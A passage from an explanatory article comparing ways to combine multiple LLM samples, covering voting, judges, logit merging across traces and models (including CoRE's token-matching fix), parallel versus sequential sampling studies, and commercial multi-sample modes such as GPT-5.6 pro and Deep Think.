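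The factor of 38 is large mostly because power sampling needs so much computation. A developer deciding whether to use Marginal Sharpening would want to compare it with a vote over the same 32 traces. By the arithmetic above, the two need almost the same amount of computation.

### What each method needs access to

Voting needs only the final answers, so it works with any model, including closed ones available only through an API. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others requires the full text of the outputs, and some versions also need an embedding model.

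Running the candidates requires the right libraries, a set of test inputs, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where faulty or harmful code can't do damage. Launer and colleagues point out that their vote then runs entirely on ordinary processors, while GenCluster's tournament needs more judge calls as the number of clusters grows.

A judge needs extra model calls and a context window that can hold all the candidates. For patches, it should ideally have access to the repository too.

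Merging has the strictest requirements. At each step, the software needs the logits for the whole vocabulary after every trace, and it must be able to add the chosen token to every context. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Wang and colleagues built ThinkMerge to work with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models that let developers adjust the logits before the model picks a token. Averaging probabilities doesn't fit that interface, which is a practical reason to average logits instead.

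In practice, only the company that runs a closed model can merge its traces. According to OpenAI's documentation for its reasoning models, customers pay for reasoning tokens, but the API does not return their text. A developer can get the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with a later request so the model can continue from it, but cannot use it to average predictions across traces. Even if an API returned all the logits, each new token would take one request per trace, or 4,000 requests for the 500-token answer.

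Merging also requires traces that finish. Marginal Sharpening returns an ordinary output when fewer than two of its traces are usable, so under a tight token limit this compute-heavy method can produce nothing better than a single sample.

### Combining different models

A vote can count answers from several models as easily as answers from one, and a judge can compare them. Merging predictions from different models is harder because each model has its own vocabulary. Token number 500 may be a whole word in one model and a word ending in another, and the vocabularies usually differ in length, so adding the logits position by position would produce nonsense.

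The models also split the same word in different places. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models answering a question whose correct answer was "epinephrine". After "epineph", one model, InternLM2.5, predicted the single token `rine`. The software had to match this to a token in the vocabulary of the main model, OpenChat-3.5, and it picked an `r` with a space in front. The merged answer was "epineph rine", which is wrong.

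Researchers have tried several ways to match tokens:

- MinED pairs each token with the one whose spelling is closest, counting how many characters would have to change.
- UniTE pairs it with a token from the main model's vocabulary that forms the beginning of the same text.
- GaC joins the vocabularies into one longer list.
- EVA starts from the tokens that both vocabularies contain and learns a mapping for the others.

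All of these methods match some tokens badly. Zeng and colleagues' method, CoRE, tries to reduce the effect of bad matches. It first averages the models' aligned probabilities. Then it multiplies each token's probability from an assistant model by $e^{-\delta/0.5}$, where $\delta$ is the difference between that probability and the average.

Suppose OpenChat and InternLM have equal weight. OpenChat gives `r` without a space 80% and `r` with a space 10%. InternLM gives `rine` 90%, which the software counts towards `r` with a space. Plain averaging gives 50% to the version with a space and 40% to the correct version without one, so the wrong token is chosen. With CoRE, InternLM's 0.9 is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so it is multiplied by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, and falls to 0.40. The wrong token now gets (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 25%, and the correct one is chosen with 40%.

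CoRE also gives each model an overall weight, which is higher when its predictions are more certain and closer to the average. But the multiplier doesn't distinguish a bad match from a real disagreement. If InternLM had been right about a token to which OpenChat gave a low probability, CoRE would have reduced InternLM's influence just as much.

Zeng and colleagues tested CoRE with the four matching methods above on six benchmarks, merging the best two or the best three of five models. CoRE raised the average score by 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three.

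These gains are relative to merging without CoRE, which scored below the best single model for the benchmark in 37 of the 48 combinations of matching method, benchmark and number of models. With CoRE, this happened in 20. The best single model for each benchmark averages 65.3 over the six benchmarks, while merging three models with CoRE gave 65.5 to 65.8, depending on the matching method, a gain of at most half a point. The experiments used small, old models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and didn't involve long reasoning traces.

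Zeng and colleagues suggest merging less often, skipping the merge where the main model is already confident or the assistant isn't. This would also avoid some bad matches, but they leave open how to choose which tokens to merge. Other methods avoid matching single tokens. In some, each model writes a short stretch of text and the method picks one. Another, which Wang and colleagues cite, searches for a text that every model can write in its own tokens.

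### Several samples or one longer chain?

The 84,000 tokens could also pay for one longer line of work, in which the model sees its previous answer and tries again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, an April 2026 study from Google DeepMind, found parallel sampling better on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v5, and tested three explanations for it:

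- **Parallel sampling selects a winner at the end.** When the researchers chose among the sequential answers in the same way, the gap on code narrowed but didn't close.
- **Sequential sampling needs a longer context.** They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on single programs stayed between 61% and 63%, so length alone does not seem to be the problem.
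- **Sequential sampling explores less.** When previous answers were in the context, models thought much less, sometimes for under 2,000 tokens on average, and they often repeated themselves. In one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer 147 in its seventh attempt and again, with nearly the same argument, in its eighth.

The third explanation has the most support. Embeddings of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sequential programs had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for its parallel ones. Good feedback can counteract the repetition. When the feedback included the models' errors on the benchmark's hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models, but a real user wouldn't have those tests.

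The study compares the methods using the same number of answers, but the amount of computation differs. In our example, suppose the first attempt takes 10,500 tokens and each later one takes only 2,500, with 2,000 for thinking and 500 for the answer. Eight sequential attempts then use 28,000 tokens, a third of the 84,000 used by eight parallel ones. The parallel runs may have done better partly because they used more tokens.

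*The Sequential Edge* (2025) compares sequential refinement with self-consistency at equal numbers of tokens and gets the opposite result. On GPQA Diamond, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, sequential refinement scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher.

The two results may be compatible. If eight runs share 16,000 tokens, each gets 2,000, and a reasoning model often can't finish within that limit, as Qwen3-8B's low scores there showed. It probably makes sense to let one run finish reasoning before spending tokens on a second. After that, a model that sees its old answer tends to repeat it, and independent runs are more likely to find something new. But *The Sequential Edge*'s comparison stops at 16,000 tokens, so it doesn't show which approach is better at 84,000.

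### Multi-sample modes in commercial products

AI companies sell modes that use more computation on a single answer, but they have published little about how these modes choose or merge outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary thinking model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". It doesn't give the number of samples or the method for combining them. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in this setting because it considered the results for the ordinary model a good enough guide.

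From GPT-5.6 on, developers can switch on a "pro" mode for the same model. According to the GPT-5.6 guide, pro mode does more work and takes longer before returning a single final answer, and developers don't need to ask for several candidate answers in their prompts. OpenAI's current documentation says the mode "aggregates the model work", but the rest of that sentence is about adding up tokens for billing, so it may not describe merging answers. Customers pay the model's standard price for all of those tokens.

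In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, one instance of GPT-5.6 directs several subagents that work in parallel, then writes a result based on theirs. OpenAI recommends this mode for tasks that divide into independent parts, so the subagents usually do different work, which leaves no set of answers to the same task to vote on.

Google's Deep Think mode also works on several lines of reasoning at once. In TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), Jack Rae of Google DeepMind describes "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other". On a mathematics problem, the system might try a proof by contradiction alongside a proof based on a known theorem, then revise or combine them before it answers. This suggests that the chains interact, unlike the independent runs in self-consistency. The April 2026 study, also from Google DeepMind, instead describes this kind of mode as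 writing several independent traces and then one solution, as ThinkMerge does. Neither account explains how the traces lead to that solution. It could be done by a judge, by a model that rewrites the candidates, or by token-by-token merging.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that runs on Deep Think. The agent generates a candidate solution and a verifier checks it. If the solution is correct, the agent returns it. If it needs small fixes, a reviser changes it and sends it back to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the agent starts again. The loop is sequential, but restarting after a critical flaw avoids some of the repetition that weakened sequential sampling in the April study.

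### Which methods suit which outputs

The last column below lists each method's cost beyond that of generating the samples. Except in rows about patches, these costs are for eight samples, each with a 10,000-token trace and a 500-token answer.

| Output | Methods | Requirements | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or option letter | Majority vote | Final answers that software can compare | Almost none |
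| Program that runs on its own | Vote over execution results | A sandbox and test inputs | 400 short runs with 50 inputs, plus a model call to write the inputs |
| Patch to a large project | Tests from all the runs, or a judge | A working copy of the project for tests, and ideally for the judge too | Every test on every patch, or up to 96 model calls for pairwise judging with critics |
| Summary or translation | Most similar candidate, or a judge | Full texts, and an embedding model or a judge with enough context | Eight embeddings, or 4,000 tokens of reading plus the judge's output |
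| Long answer after a reasoning trace | Token-by-token merging | Logits at every step and all the contexts in memory, so usually open weights | Up to 80,000 tokens of reading |
| Answers from different models | Vote or judge, or merging with matched vocabularies | Only the outputs for a vote or judge, but every model's logits for merging | Little for a vote, but merging has to run all the models at every token it merges |
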